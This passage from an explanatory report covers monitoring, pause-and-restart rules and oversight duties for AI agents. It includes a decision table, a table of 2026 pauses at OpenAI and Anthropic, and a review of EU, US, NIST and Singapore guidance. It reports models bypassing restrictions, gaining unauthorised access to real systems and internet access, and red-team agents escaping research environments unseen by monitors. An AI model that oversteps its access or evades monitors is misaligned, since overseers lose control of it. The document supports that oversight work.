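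This works less well when the old monitor can stop an agent, because the trajectory then ends early and the new monitor may not be able to flag what would have come next. In a simulation, the operator can have both monitors record their verdicts without acting on them. OpenAI ran its safeguards in this observation-only mode during the test based on the Hugging Face incident. With live agents that could do serious harm, she should keep the old monitor able to intervene and accept a less complete comparison.

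### When to restrict or stop

The operator should write the rule before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep a particular run going. This is one possible version:

| Finding | Action |
|---|---|
| A sign that an agent has crossed a security boundary or may do severe, irreversible harm | Pause the activity unless someone can quickly show that the alarm is false |
| An agent capable of such harm is running without a working monitor | Pause it until the monitor covers it |
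| Confirmed harm that staff can reverse, or an audited failure rate clearly above the limit set before release | Remove the tool or permission involved, or require a person's approval |
| More alerts but no more confirmed cases | Keep the agent running and check the monitor and the traffic |

The first row puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If $q$ is the chance that the alarm is true, $H$ the harm a pause would prevent and $C$ the cost of pausing, a pause is worthwhile when

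$$qH > C.$$

If a pause costs $20,000 and could prevent $5 million of harm, it is worthwhile whenever $q$ is above 0.4%, so the operator should pause even if only one such alarm in 100 is true. The operator should not pause for every minor alert, because $H$ may be less than $C$.

Restarting should also require the operator to know what caused the failure, reproduce it in a scenario, and show that the repair works on the cases she held back. Someone other than the team waiting to resume should check this evidence.

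OpenAI and Anthropic paused work several times in 2026:

| Pause | Reason | Return to work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal use of its long-running model (disclosed July 20) | The model bypassed restrictions | Limited access, after a replay of past failures under new safeguards |
| OpenAI, two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release (disclosed August 18) | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible cyber abilities | Its largest run stayed on hold until August 28, and some smaller ones for longer |
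| Anthropic, outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, higher-risk reinforcement learning (disclosed August 31) | Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems | Outside evaluations and most training had resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models (September) | A research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error | Resumed on October 1, after 11 days |

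Most of these pauses came after a safeguard failed, and neither company has published a failure rate that would trigger a pause. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm comes closest to the first row of the rule.

Both companies' conditions for resuming work resemble the second row. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they met new security requirements. OpenAI estimates that its extended monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments closed until someone could review them by hand, and others until it had an updated classifier.

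*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a LessWrong commentary, argues that a classifier must alert a person who investigates, because blocking each attempt is not enough. This seems right for an agent that will spend an hour looking for a way past a restriction, and Anthropic's evaluation classifier does alert someone.

The evidence for restarting came mostly from the companies. Before October 1, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI repaired those flaws. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That statement does not rule out a harder route.

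### Binding rules and recommendations

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 14 requires that a person be able to interrupt such a system. These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27 moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside both groups.

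The Act has separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers who sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree, in Commitment 3, to keep assessing and reducing risks once a model is on the market. Signing is voluntary, but the Code helps developers meet duties that are mandatory under the Act. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models.

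NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring, by Rao and colleagues, draws on workshops and a literature review to list gaps and open questions. It quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor, but it is not binding and doesn't prescribe a method. *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve*, a summary by the software vendor RadarFirst, lists the report's six categories of monitoring as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. An operator could use these categories to look for neglected areas, but not to decide what recall is good enough.

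The Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes itself as a scientific agenda and "not a policy document". Its research priorities include monitors that work even when a system tries to evade them, ways to observe groups of agents, and more outside awareness of how developers use AI internally. Its companion report gives more practical advice, recommending that stop controls work outside the agent's own reasoning and that operators be able to slow, pause or isolate an agent as well as shut it down. It also recommends that whoever controls the environment be responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. The report describes Singapore's governance framework for agents as "mandating" checks after deployment, but that framework is voluntary.

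Casper and Mindermann also call for shared incident reporting, which they compare to competing aircraft manufacturers pooling accident data. Shared reports would give operators scenarios from failures they had not experienced themselves. For example, Anthropic has already used details that OpenAI published about the Hugging Face incident to build some of its simulations.
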